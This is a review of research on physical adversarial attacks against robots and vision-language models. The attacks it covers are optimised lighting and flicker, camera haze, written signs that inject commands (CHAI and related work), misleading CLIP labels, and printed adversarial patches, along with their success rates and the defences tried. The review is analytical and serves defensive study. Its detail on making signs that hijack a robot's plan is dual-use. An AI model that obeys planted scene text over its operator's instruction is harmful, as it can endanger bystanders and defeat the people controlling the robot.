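Suppose one four-step path has distances of 8, 9, 5 and 2 m and another has 8, 6, 5 and 5 m. The distances add up to 24 m on both paths, but the weighted scores are 12.25 and 13.75. The second path scores higher because the agent is farther away at the end, when it has little chance to recover.

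A second stage switches the light on and off during the trip. At each step, the software runs the agent's model on the current view with the light on and with it off to predict which way the agent would turn. It then uses the setting that would point the agent further from its target.

The table gives attack success rates for both stages and for two simpler attacks, one that sets a random brightness and one that recolours the walls by trial and error.

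| Agent and task | Random brightness | Recoloured walls | Searched brightness | Searched brightness plus switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, ObjectNav | 23.2% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, Fetch | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, RoomVisit | 23.8% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, ObjectNav | 12.2% | 37.6% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 17.3% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, RoomVisit | 15.1% | 45.5% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

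For ObjectNav, these percentages are consistent with successful trips falling from 106 to 4 for SPOC and from 165 to 78 for FLaRe, out of 200 each. The 100% for SPOC on Fetch is probably based on only about 30 trips, because SPOC's developers reported 14% success on that task without any attack.

The study does not report the number of queries or the maximum number of rounds in the brightness search. Each round takes two complete runs. Switching takes two model calls per step, or about 470 on an average SPOC ObjectNav trip of 234 steps.

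### How much of this is chance

Before designing the attack, the researchers ran SPOC on 200 ObjectNav trips at each of 21 brightness levels. The success rate varied irregularly with brightness, and the best and worst levels differed by nearly 10 percentage points, so no single brightness did much harm. The 60% comes from choosing a brightness separately for each trip and stopping as soon as that trip fails.

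This matters because SPOC picks its moves at random, using the probabilities its network assigns to them, so it can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. The published figures suggest that its successes in normal light varied from one run of the experiment to the next. The 60.4% for searched brightness fits 64 failures among 106 normally successful trips, but no whole number of failures out of 106 gives the 23.2% for random brightness, which fits 23 out of 99.

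Suppose each run of a normally successful trip has an independent 23% chance of failing. Two rounds of the search involve four runs, and the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.77^4 \approx 65\%$$

That is more than the search achieved. Repeated runs would produce fewer failures than this because trips differ in difficulty, but the study has no control in which the agent repeats each trip in unchanged light. The scoring formula also made little difference, as FLaRe's attack success rates fell by only 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points when the researchers scored just the agent's final distance from the goal.

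The switching results are stronger evidence. The brightness search had left 42 of SPOC's ObjectNav trips intact, and switching stopped 38 of them, far more than chance would. The same number of switches at random moments stopped 27, so flickering accounted for most of the stopped trips, whatever its timing. The attack needed many switches, though, and its success rate was only 65% when it was limited to three per trip. For FLaRe on the same task, even unlimited switching stopped only 9 of the remaining 87 trips, about the rate for a single random brightness.

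### Lighting in a real room

The simulator has one light for the whole house. A real house has several lamps and daylight, but an attacker could keep the brightness steady with a dimmer and closed blinds, or switch the light with a remote-controlled bulb. Repeating the search would be harder. The attacker would have to return the robot to its starting point for every run, and the switching method needs the model's response to the same instant in light and in darkness, which requires a copy of the model outside a simulator.

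A real camera also adjusts to the light. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four learned models on a robot arm at about 520 lux and again at about 45 lux. In the dimmer light, images from the front camera were 3% darker and those from the wrist camera 19% darker, most likely because both cameras set their exposure automatically. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 trials at the higher light level and 19 of 40 at the lower. Cowling did not lock the exposure to confirm this explanation, and did not test flicker or brighter light. Automatic exposure takes a moment to respond, so it would probably protect a robot better from a steady change than from rapid switching.

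Unoptimised changes in brightness often do little harm, even in simulation, where no camera compensates for them. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the camera images of two recent VLN agents much darker or brighter, and success fell by only 3 to 4 points. In *RoboLab* (2026), simulated robot arms still succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials when light intensity varied by a factor of 500.

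The effect also depends on the type of robot. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) combined low light with the grainy noise it causes in a camera sensor. Success fell by about 30 points for two agents that use only colour images, but low light barely affected VLFM, which also measures distance. SPOC and FLaRe belong to the more vulnerable, colour-only group.

Coloured light may be harder for a camera to correct. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for harmful spotlight settings over 300 trials in simulation, scoring each by how far a robot arm strayed from its normal path and whether it failed. They then tried several candidates on a real arm and kept the most effective. With automatic exposure and white balance on, the spotlight cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, from 67.5% to 0%, and that of π0.5 from 77.5% to 25%,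 over 40 trials each. The attack used the same light setting in every trial. This is the best evidence so far that a lighting search can produce a physical attack, although the arm did not have to navigate.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* describes its lighting as realistic because households keep lights at a steady level and sometimes switch them on or off, but no people judged it. The claim is plausible for steady brightness, which a person would have little reason to question. It is less plausible for the most effective version, because anyone at home would notice lights that keep going on and off as a robot drives past.

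### AdvNav's three feedback signals

*AdvNav* adds a pattern of smooth, cloudy noise to every frame from the robot's camera, which the researchers compare to haze or dust on the lens. Because the method changes the images and not the room, it tests how robust the robot is to a degraded view and does not by itself demonstrate a physical attack.

A few numbers define the noise pattern, which keeps the search manageable. Three signals guide it:

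- The trajectory score rises when the agent stops farther from its goal and when its SPL, which accounts for both success and detours, goes down.
- The action-level reward compares two probabilities at each step, that of the correct move and that of the most likely wrong one.
- The deviation indicator records whether the agent left the correct route.

The trajectory score often stays the same from one try to the next, because a slightly stronger haze may not change the agent's route at all. The action-level reward picks up progress that the route doesn't reveal:

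$$R = \sum_{t} \left(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{correct}}\right)$$

Suppose the agent gives the correct door a probability of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20, so the step contributes −0.50. With some haze, the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.45. The agent still takes the correct door, but the contribution rises to −0.05, which marks this haze as worth developing.

In each round, the software tries ten variations of the current noise. It evaluates those that pushed the agent off its route by the trajectory score and the rest by the action-level reward, giving priority to the first group. The software keeps the best variation that improves on the current noise, and combines and mutates the most successful patterns to produce the next ten. If no variation improves on the current noise, the software keeps that noise and switches from adding patterns to subtracting them.

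The search could last up to 20 rounds per instruction but took 6.77 on average. Attacking one instruction therefore took about 68 complete trips, or nearly four minutes of computing.

### What the haze did to two kinds of agent

The tests took place in 11 scanned indoor scenes. HAMT, the Transformer-based agent that Yang and colleagues attacked with recoloured furniture, received 2,349 instructions. MapGPT received 165 and ran on two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V. The table compares AdvNav's attack success rates with those of three simpler image changes, each with its own search and the same number of queries.

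| Change to the image | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black patch over part of the view | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Grainy noise | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| AdvNav's haze | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

For HAMT, the percentages in all four rows fit the same 1,487 normally successful trips, of which the haze stopped 739. HAMT seems to behave the same way each time it runs in unchanged conditions, so chance failures are unlikely to have inflated its results. A search over brightness achieved strikingly little against HAMT, compared with 60% against SPOC. One attack alters the image and the other the light in the scene, but the contrast still adds to the suspicion that chance contributed to SPOC's failures.

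MapGPT's percentages imply a different number of normal successes in each row, so its results probably vary between runs. But chance can't explain most of the haze's effect, because the black patch stopped a far smaller share of trips with the same number of tries.

Hiding part of the view hurt HAMT much more than changing the brightness of the whole image did, while the reverse was true for MapGPT. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model a robot uses would therefore have trouble choosing a simple change in advance. The haze worked best against both agents, but the search had to adapt it to each one.

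The results also varied between buildings. Against HAMT, the attack success rate ranged from 34% to 100%, although the 100% appears to be based on only six trips.

### Attacking a robot whose model is secret

Both studies describe their attacks as black-box because neither uses gradients, but the attacks still assume access that an outsider may not have. The brightness search requires less access. It needs the location of the goal and the robot's position over time, which an observer could record on video. Someone who bought the same robot could rehearse the attack in a similar room without learning anything about its navigation model.

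*AdvNav* needs the probability of every possible move, which can't be learned by watching the robot. In a smaller test on HAMT, random search stopped 23.4% of normally successful trips, and a search guided by the trajectory score stopped 30.9%. Using the action-level reward instead, which depends on the move probabilities, raised this to 45.7%, and using both raised it to 47.9%. Most of the advantage over random search therefore disappears if a company keeps its model's probabilities private. The attacker would also need a way to insert the haze into the camera feed.

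Each study chose its brightness or haze for one trip and then counted the result on that same trip. This shows that many trips have some condition under which the robot fails, which helps developers find weaknesses. But an attacker usually has to prepare the scene before knowing the robot's next instruction. Yang and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing their furniture with a route and an instruction that they had not used to design it.

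## Experiments with written signs and labels

Designing adversarial surfaces or harmful lighting takes long calculations or many trial runs. A written sign may need neither, because many robots now use models that can read, though a robot may read a sign and still not act on it. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 written notes on vision-language models that plan a sorting robot's movements. A note rarely misled a model unless the model's reasoning mentioned it, and even then the attack often failed. The models differed in how often they attended to the text and how often they then followed it.

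### Words as evidence and words as orders

CLIP, a 2021 model that many robots use to recognise objects, treats words in a scene as evidence about what is there. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, $v$ for a picture and $w$ for a phrase, and training raises the similarity

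$$s = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

for pairs that belong together and lowers it for pairs that don't. To find a cup, the robot looks for the object whose picture is most similar to the phrase "a cup". A printed word also shifts $v$ towards the phrase with the same meaning, so a box labelled as a cup can score like a cup. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, point to earlier research that traced the effect to a few components in the later layers of CLIP's image network, which pass information about text on to the final result.

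Larger vision-language models, which answer questions and write plans, can also treat words in a scene as orders. They convert the camera image into the same internal form as the operator's written prompt, and a single language model processes both. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that this form does not record who wrote the words in the image or whether they have any authority.

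Adversarial patches exploit image features that mean nothing to people and often differ between models. Chang and colleagues calculated pixel noise that made the open model Qwen2.5-VL adopt the attacker's plan in 94% of cases, but the same noise worked on GPT-4o in only about 1%. Because designers want robots to be able to read, the same words on a sign can work on many models without any calculation.

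### CHAI's search over wording and appearance

Whether a sign fools a model can depend on its colours as well as its wording. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that, while pedestrians were crossing, a driving model correctly ignored a sign telling it to go on, but obeyed the same word in different colours. The attack, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", therefore searches for wording and colours together. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker knows the operator's standing instructions to the model.

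The search looks for a sign $\pi$ that works on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

Here $g$ adds the sign to image $I_i$, $f$ gives the model's answer to the resulting image and the operator's prompt $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. As with the 3D-printed turtle, one design has to work in many views.

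There are far too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes short phrases one at a time. The software tests each phrase on the images in plain, high-contrast colours, and the language model uses the result to propose the next, until there are ten. The second stage starts with random combinations of these phrases and colours. The software keeps the combinations that work best, makes similar ones more likely in the next round, and repeats.

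Burbano and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- In emergency landing, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- In driving, a system called DriveLM answers questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. In a typical case, the car should wait for pedestrians, and the sign tells it to move off or turn.
- In tracking, a drone system called CloudTrack picks out cars and asks a vision-language model which one fits the operator's description. The attacker puts a label on a decoy car.

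The attack success rate here is the share of images for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The table compares GPT-4o with InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. The no-sign figures are for the new images, which the search had not used.

| Task and model | No sign | CHAI, images used in the search | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
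| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The highest figure is 92.5%, rounded to "up to 93%" in the paper's conclusion. The introduction gives 95.5%, which does not appear in the results. In the driving task, InternVL2.5 often chose the attacker's action even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake without a sign but followed the signs more often on new images, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability.

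Wording generally mattered more than colour. When the search could adjust only the colours of a poorly chosen phrase, GPT-4o followed the sign in 6.3% of landing images and no tracking images, so the mere presence of a sign was not enough. Well-chosen phrases in plain colours raised the rates to 25.5% for landing and 86.5% for tracking. Optimising the colours too made a large difference for landing but little for tracking, where the label already supplied the evidence the model used. In one example, the model rejected a real but unmarked police car because it had no identifying text, then accepted a civilian sports car whose label matched the operator's description.

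Signs designed for a single landing image worked on 84% of the images they were designed for but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many images worked on 71% of new ones. Burbano and colleagues also tried an optimised patch on the landing task. The patch succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the roof, and in 40% when it covered 64%. They tested the patch on a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison with signs is approximate.

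Most of these tests used still images, but the researchers also flew a simulated drone towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of flights when a sign there marked it as safe.

The physical trials used printed signs, photographed with the camera of a small robot car. The light varied, as did the position of a second car that blocked the way. The correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the second car and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the second car and 42% with a sign beside the route. These are rates of wrong commands given in response to photographs, not of collisions.

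GPT-4o's explanations suggest that its vision was working. It identified the car in front, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, read the sign, and concluded that the sign made it safe to proceed. In another example, a planted sign made the model turn left at a junction where it had previously obeyed a real stop sign.

### How size, distance and angle affect a sign

CHAI's attacker can test phrases on the robot's model in advance. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can't do this and doesn't know what the user will ask. A language model wrote 100 candidate texts, and software pasted each into pictures at random places, sizes and angles. A second model tried to read them, and the researchers kept the text it read most reliably. To choose a location, they used CLIP as a stand-in for the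 robot's model and looked for places where CLIP's attention stayed high over a series of frames. In one real scene, the same text succeeded 70%, 82% and 87% of the time in three places, with the highest rate where CLIP's attention was strongest.

The texts addressed the robot by the name its operator had given it. In a small demonstration, two of four commercial models ignored an order on a sign until it included their name. All four ignored an order addressed to a robot with a different name, but this is weaker evidence because a model that followed the sign literally would have done the same.

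Ling and colleagues tested ten models in simulated buildings and streets. On navigation questions, seven of them gave the attacker's answer 86% to 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so about 30% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the attacker's chosen word, so a model that merely reported what the sign said could count as fooled.

Six of the models then guided a real wheeled robot through an office, another building and an outdoor road area, with success rates of 80% to 98%. The table shows how the results varied with conditions. Ten volunteers rated how legible the text was in the camera images, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

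| Condition | Attack success across six models | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 81–99% | 5 |
| 3 m away | 50–89% | 4 |
| 4 m away | 36–71% | 3 |
| 5 m away | 5–36% | 2 |
| Viewed straight on | 67–99% | 5 |
| Viewed at 45° | 53–82% | 4 |
| Viewed at 60° | 3–31% | 3 |
| Night | 55–97% | 3 |
| Camera shaking on grass | 25–55% | 2 |

The paper calls the attack highly robust to viewing angle, but the results at 60° contradict this. A sign seen at 60° looks half as wide, so it fills half the area in the image. Moving back from 2 m to 2.8 m would also halve its area, yet the attack still succeeded 50% to 89% of the time at 3 m, so the narrowing of the letters probably matters more than the lost area. People rated the text at 60° as legible as the text at night, when the attack usually worked, so a badly angled sign can still be readable to passers-by when the attack fails.

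Viewing angle is a particular problem for a sign on the side wall of a corridor. Suppose a robot drives parallel to the wall, 1 m away. It sees the sign at 79° from straight on when the sign is 5 m ahead, and at 45° when it is 1 m ahead. A forward-facing camera with a 90° field of view loses the sign at that point, so it never gets a better angle. A sign on the end wall, by contrast, stays straight ahead and grows larger as the robot approaches. Ling and colleagues' robot looked in four directions, which would let it read signs on side walls too.

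Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, treated the position and orientation of a sign-bearing object, such as a whiteboard, as the main thing to optimise. The attacker wanted a model to describe a scene as a different kind of place. Each possible placement $\Theta$ received the score

$$J(\Theta) = Y(\Theta) - \lambda V(\Theta)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if not, and $V$ runs from 0 for a physically realistic placement to 1 for an impossible one, such as a whiteboard floating in mid-air. An AI model judged the realism. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a floating sign that worked would score at least 0.7, while a perfectly realistic one that failed would score 0. The method therefore prefers realistic placements only among those that work equally well.

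In each round, a model proposed four placements. The software estimated the scores of any that closely resembled earlier ones and tested the rest. Across a virtual office, home and suburb, the chosen placements succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of camera frames, depending on the models and the camera's route. A single proposed placement succeeded in 29% to 54% of frames, and the best of four random but plausible placements succeeded in 41% to 56.5%, so part of the gain came from having more tries. Li and Chen did not count replies that only mentioned the text, so their definition of success is stricter than Ling and colleagues'.

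The researchers also placed real objects in an office, a home and a suburban street, following a model's written suggestions. The attack succeeded in 56% of frames with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 frames included digitally blurred, darkened, cropped and otherwise altered copies, so there were fewer separate photographs. The models only described the images, and the researchers did not test whether a robot would go to the wrong place.

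### Misleading labels in household pick-and-place

Iranmanesh and Liu traced how an error caused by a label affected a robot's movements. Their simulated household robot had to find an object, pick it up and take it to a given destination. The attacker put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's likely route, closer to its starting point than the real object.

Even without an attack, the robot never found the object in 860 of 1,199 test episodes, failed to pick it up in 159, and failed to reach the destination with it in 121. Adding a sticker to these episodes would have revealed little because the robot might have failed anyway, so the researchers kept only the 10 episodes it completed and the 49 in which it failed only at the last step, putting the object down.

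In 40 of these 59 episodes (68%), the sticker made the robot pick up the wrong thing. In the other 19, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the successful attacks. The rate applies only to the 5% of episodes that the robot could nearly or fully complete. In the rest, a robot that can't find an object such as a cup may not find the sticker either. The study reports no comparison with a blank sticker or one that named a different object.

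The robot's original software was not vulnerable to written labels. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. The original detector still outlined each object, but CLIP compared the image inside the outline with the name of the goal and could overrule the detector's classification if the similarity reached 0.28. Without stickers, the correct object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the goal's name scored in the same range as the real object, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and still accept the object.

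Once CLIP had accepted the sticker, the robot stored the sticker's location on a 3D map as the goal. In several episodes the robot kept exploring and came back later to pick it up. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, which are more worrying for a household, it picked up a knife lying in front of the sticker, because the label was visible in the background of the knife's picture.

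The researchers suggest three defences but did not test them. The robot could confirm a label from several angles before storing it, treat any object with printed text as suspect, or run CLIP again just before grasping. The last would probably not help much against a sticker in plain view, since CLIP would read the same word again.

### Which signs a robot should obey

The simplest defence would be to make robots ignore all text, but they would then drive past road-closed signs or touch wet paint. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that tells a car to turn right, which might direct it around a roadblock, apply only to a car park, or send it over a cliff. The wording is the same in each case, so the robot has to judge whether the instruction makes sense in its surroundings. Chang and colleagues call a robot's failure to do this "trust boundary confusion".

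The researchers gave models a user's instruction and a picture containing either a legitimate warning or a misleading order, then recorded whether the resulting plan was closer to the instruction or to the text in the picture. Most of the detailed results concern image-editing software, where a typical legitimate warning forbids changes to a copyrighted picture. Six of the seven models ignored legitimate warnings more often than they followed them. GPT-4o followed 65% of the warnings and 8% of the misleading orders, while GPT-5 followed about 4% of the warnings and none of the orders. GPT-5 therefore appears to have resisted the attack by ignoring almost all text in the scene. In a smaller test with household robot tasks, most models followed misleading orders more readily than helpful warnings.

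GPT-4o's 8% is surprisingly low compared with its results with CHAI. One likely reason is that CHAI's models had to answer an open question, such as which roof was safe, and the sign supplied an answer. In Chang and colleagues' test, the text had to override an explicit command from the user. The text was also small, plain and unoptimised, and it sat in a corner of the image. Giving a robot precise instructions may therefore make it harder to mislead with a sign.

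The proposed defense uses three calls to a vision-language model. The first call transcribes every sign, label and symbol without acting on any of them. The second compares this text with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the setting, and classifies it as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan, following the user's instruction instead of the sign if the sign is misleading. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with plain text in the image.

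| Defence | Misleading orders followed | Legitimate warnings followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Extract the text with reading software and check it | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Remove all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Transcribe, judge, then plan | 1.1% | 99.0% |

With the remedy, all seven models followed at most 3.3% of misleading orders, and six followed at least 90% of legitimate warnings. DeepSeek-VL followed only 38% of the warnings. The first two steps, transcription and judgement, were both necessary. With transcription alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36% of misleading orders, up from 5.5% without the remedy, presumably because the transcript made them more prominent. With judgement alone, it followed almost no legitimate warnings.

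There is less evidence that the remedy works on robots. In single demonstrations, it made a robot arm heed a wet-paint warning and ignore words in a nearby artwork, and made a drone reject a false claim that a crowded roof was safe. Three calls take longer than one, which matters in a moving vehicle. Counterfeit warnings are harder to handle because the second step lets genuine prohibitions override the user. An attacker who only wants to stop a delivery robot could therefore put up a convincing closure notice. Chang and colleagues did not test such a notice, and judging it correctly might require information that isn't in the scene.

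Other defences involve the same dilemma. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text in the image gave the best protection but also removed useful signs, while masking only suspicious keywords let many attacks through. Li and Chen told models to ignore instructions in the image, which reduced attack success from about 64% to between 43% and 49%. Burbano and colleagues note that a household robot could accept orders only from people it recognises, but a car on a public road has to obey roadworkers it doesn't recognise.

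### Readable but unsuspicious

A sign has to be legible, but it can still look natural, since people expect posters on walls and labels on bottles and rarely ask who put them there. Ling and colleagues therefore put their texts on paper bags, books, screens and posters. Burbano and colleagues suggest using a removable display that the attacker could clear afterwards, or a language that local people don't read. GPT-4o followed their driving signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. However, using a language other than English can make an attack much less effective on some models. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% for English text to between 19% and 24% for Chinese, French and Spanish, while the rate against GPT-4o fell only from 95% to about 88%.

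None of these studies tested whether bystanders would notice a sign, find it suspicious or take it down. Ling and colleagues' volunteers rated only legibility. Li and Chen came closest. Twelve people rated 270 images from their virtual scenes on a scale from 1 (completely artificial) to 7 (perfectly realistic). The optimised placements averaged 4.6, compared with 3.7 for single proposals and 3.9 for a method that concentrated on realism. A score of 4 was neutral, so even the best placements looked only slightly realistic on average. The instructions covered shadows, support, size and perspective but not whether the words belonged there, so a whiteboard with bizarre text could score well if it hung properly on a wall.

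It may well be the wording that makes people suspicious of such a sign. An order that addresses a robot by name, or tells it to disregard its instructions, would look strange in most homes and offices. Li and Chen compared an explicit order with a greeting that implied the viewer was in a different kind of building. The order misled the model in 66.9% of cases and the greeting in 44.6%. An AI judge rated the greeting somewhat more realistic, at 67.8 out of 100 against 61.5, but no human raters compared the two.

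## Tests with printed patches and real robots

A written sign usually still works when printed and put on a real wall, because its letters are large and simple. An adversarial patch relies on exact colours and fine patterns, which a printer can distort and a distant camera may fail to record. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch also stays fixed once in place, so its effect depends on the path and distance of the passing camera. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of these problems one or two at a time, with ordinary cameras or robot arms.

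### Printing and lighting

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared the same patches before and after printing. The patches were meant to hide a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant from two object detectors. The researchers first pasted them into photographs, then printed them as stickers on an industrial printer and photographed the objects from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the stickers, so the stickers had less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect. One detector was more confident about the plant with a sticker (0.87) than without one (0.81).

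These averages cover only ten pairs of object and detector, and the researchers used the patch software's default settings. Patches designed more carefully for print might lose less of their effect.

After printing, 99% of a patch's pixels differed from the digital original, but this measure counts even the slightest change. When three cameras photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The two cases differed more in the size of the changes. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 after printing and 75 between repeated photographs.

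Lighting alters the colours again. A printed surface reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so halving the light also halves the difference in brightness between neighbouring squares. If two squares reach the camera at 0.8 and 0.2 in full light, they reach it at 0.4 and 0.1 in half light, and the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Automatic exposure can restore much of the brightness, as it probably did in Cowling's dimmed room, but it also amplifies camera noise.

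Biton and colleagues avoided these losses by designing patches with a projector. The projector displays a pattern on the object, a camera photographs it, and software repeatedly adjusts the pattern, so the design accounts for camera noise and room lighting. In one demonstration, a digital patch cut a detector's confidence score for a cup from 1.0 to 0.4. The score returned to 1.0 when the researchers printed the patch, but a projected patch hid the cup from the detector completely. The method needs a stationary object, a suitable surface and a clear line of sight, and in most buildings a projector aimed at the furniture would attract attention.

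### How distance erases fine detail

As a camera moves away from a patch, each pixel has to average the colours of a larger area. Many robot models make this worse by shrinking the camera image before they process it. The width of a patch in the image, in pixels, is

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

where $W$ is the patch's real width, $d$ is its distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera with a 90° field of view and an image 224 pixels across, a common input size for VLA models, $f$ is 112.

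Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, used a patch 25 cm wide, made of 50 by 50 coloured squares. Each square is 5 mm across. Suppose the squares alternate between brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, like a chessboard. From about 1.1 m, the example camera's pixels each cover two squares by two, and every pixel records

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9}{4} = 0.5$$

The chessboard now appears as a plain grey sheet. If the squares were 5 cm across instead, most pixels would fall inside a single square and still record 0.9 or 0.1.

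A real adversarial pattern is less regular, so it fades more gradually. If the colours of neighbouring squares are unrelated, averaging an area $k$ squares wide and $k$ squares high divides the contrast by about $k$:

| Distance | Width of patch in the image | Squares across each pixel | Contrast left in the finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 56 pixels | 0.9 | Nearly all |
| 1 m | 28 pixels | 1.8 | 56% |
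| 2 m | 14 pixels | 3.6 | 28% |
| 4 m | 7 pixels | 7.1 | 14% |

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, designed patches that lose less in this way. As it computes a patch, their software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and gives each region a single colour, so averaging blurs only the edges of the regions.

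The patches were tested on a person detector using average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false alarms. The score was 100 without a patch and 92 with a patch of random noise. An earlier adversarial patch reduced it to 25, and the two new ones reduced it to 22 and 16. A patch whose colours were grouped only after the calculation had finished was less effective, with a score of 31.

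However, patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions did little harm, and using far more than 1,000 made them no more effective. On a 25 cm patch, 1,000 regions would each be about 8 mm wide, and the example camera would have to be within about 0.9 m for each region to fill a pixel. Other models may need less detail than this detector did, but a poster-sized pattern can become too small to work even at short range.

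Colour restrictions had a less predictable effect. Designers often add a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Without this penalty, the earlier patch's score rose from 25 to 45, which means it worked less well, even though the software had more colours to choose from. The comparison used only one patch of each kind, so the difference may come from chance in the calculation.

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities. The screen let them switch patches without moving anything, but using it meant they did not measure printing errors. Between 2 m and 9 m, the patches tended to become less effective with distance, but the detector's score made large, erratic jumps. The new patches usually did better than the earlier one. When real people held patches and moved about, both kinds failed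 in most of the positions tested. In digital images, the patches had some effect on detectors other than the one used to design them, but in the physical tests this effect was too weak for the researchers to report.

### Viewing angle and movement

Other tests with printed patches and person detectors also show that patches become less effective with distance and at wider angles. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 30 patches and 540 phone images. Average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m. Detectors with defensive software scored 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30° of straight on than at other angles. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore 24 cm patches. The researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and the patches worked best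 from straight ahead and at 1 to 1.5 m.

A moving camera adds blur. If a robot turns at 30° per second and its camera exposes each image for 20 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.6° during the exposure, or about 1.2 pixels in the 224-pixel image. At 1.1 m, that smears the colours across roughly two more of the patch's 5 mm squares. Driving straight towards the patch causes much less blur, and a robot that stops to take each picture has almost none.

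Smooth patterns remain more effective when camera images are degraded. In *Tex3D*, Chen and colleagues blurred and compressed a robot arm's simulated camera images, and added noise to them, while the arm handled an object with one of their adversarial textures. The arm still failed in about 87% of trials, compared with 88% without these changes. The textures consist of gradual colour changes, so they have little fine detail to lose.

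### One patch for many robot models

An attacker who prints a patch may not know which model the robot runs. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a universal patch, one that works across tasks and on models whose internals the attacker has never seen. They calculated it on OpenVLA to distort the features that the model extracts from an image, rather than to produce a particular wrong movement. They targeted features because related models extract similar ones. A simple linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a second model's features from those of OpenVLA.

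The researchers made one version of the patch using simulator footage and another using recordings of real robots. The table shows how often simulated arms completed their tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained and much faster version of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and different training data. The figures for these two models come from 400 simulated runs per condition.

| Model under attack | No patch | Patch made with simulated footage | Patch made with real footage |
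|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, used to design the patch | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all the tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each group of tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patch transferred well to OpenVLA's close relatives but barely to π0, which lost only 6 to 9 percentage points.

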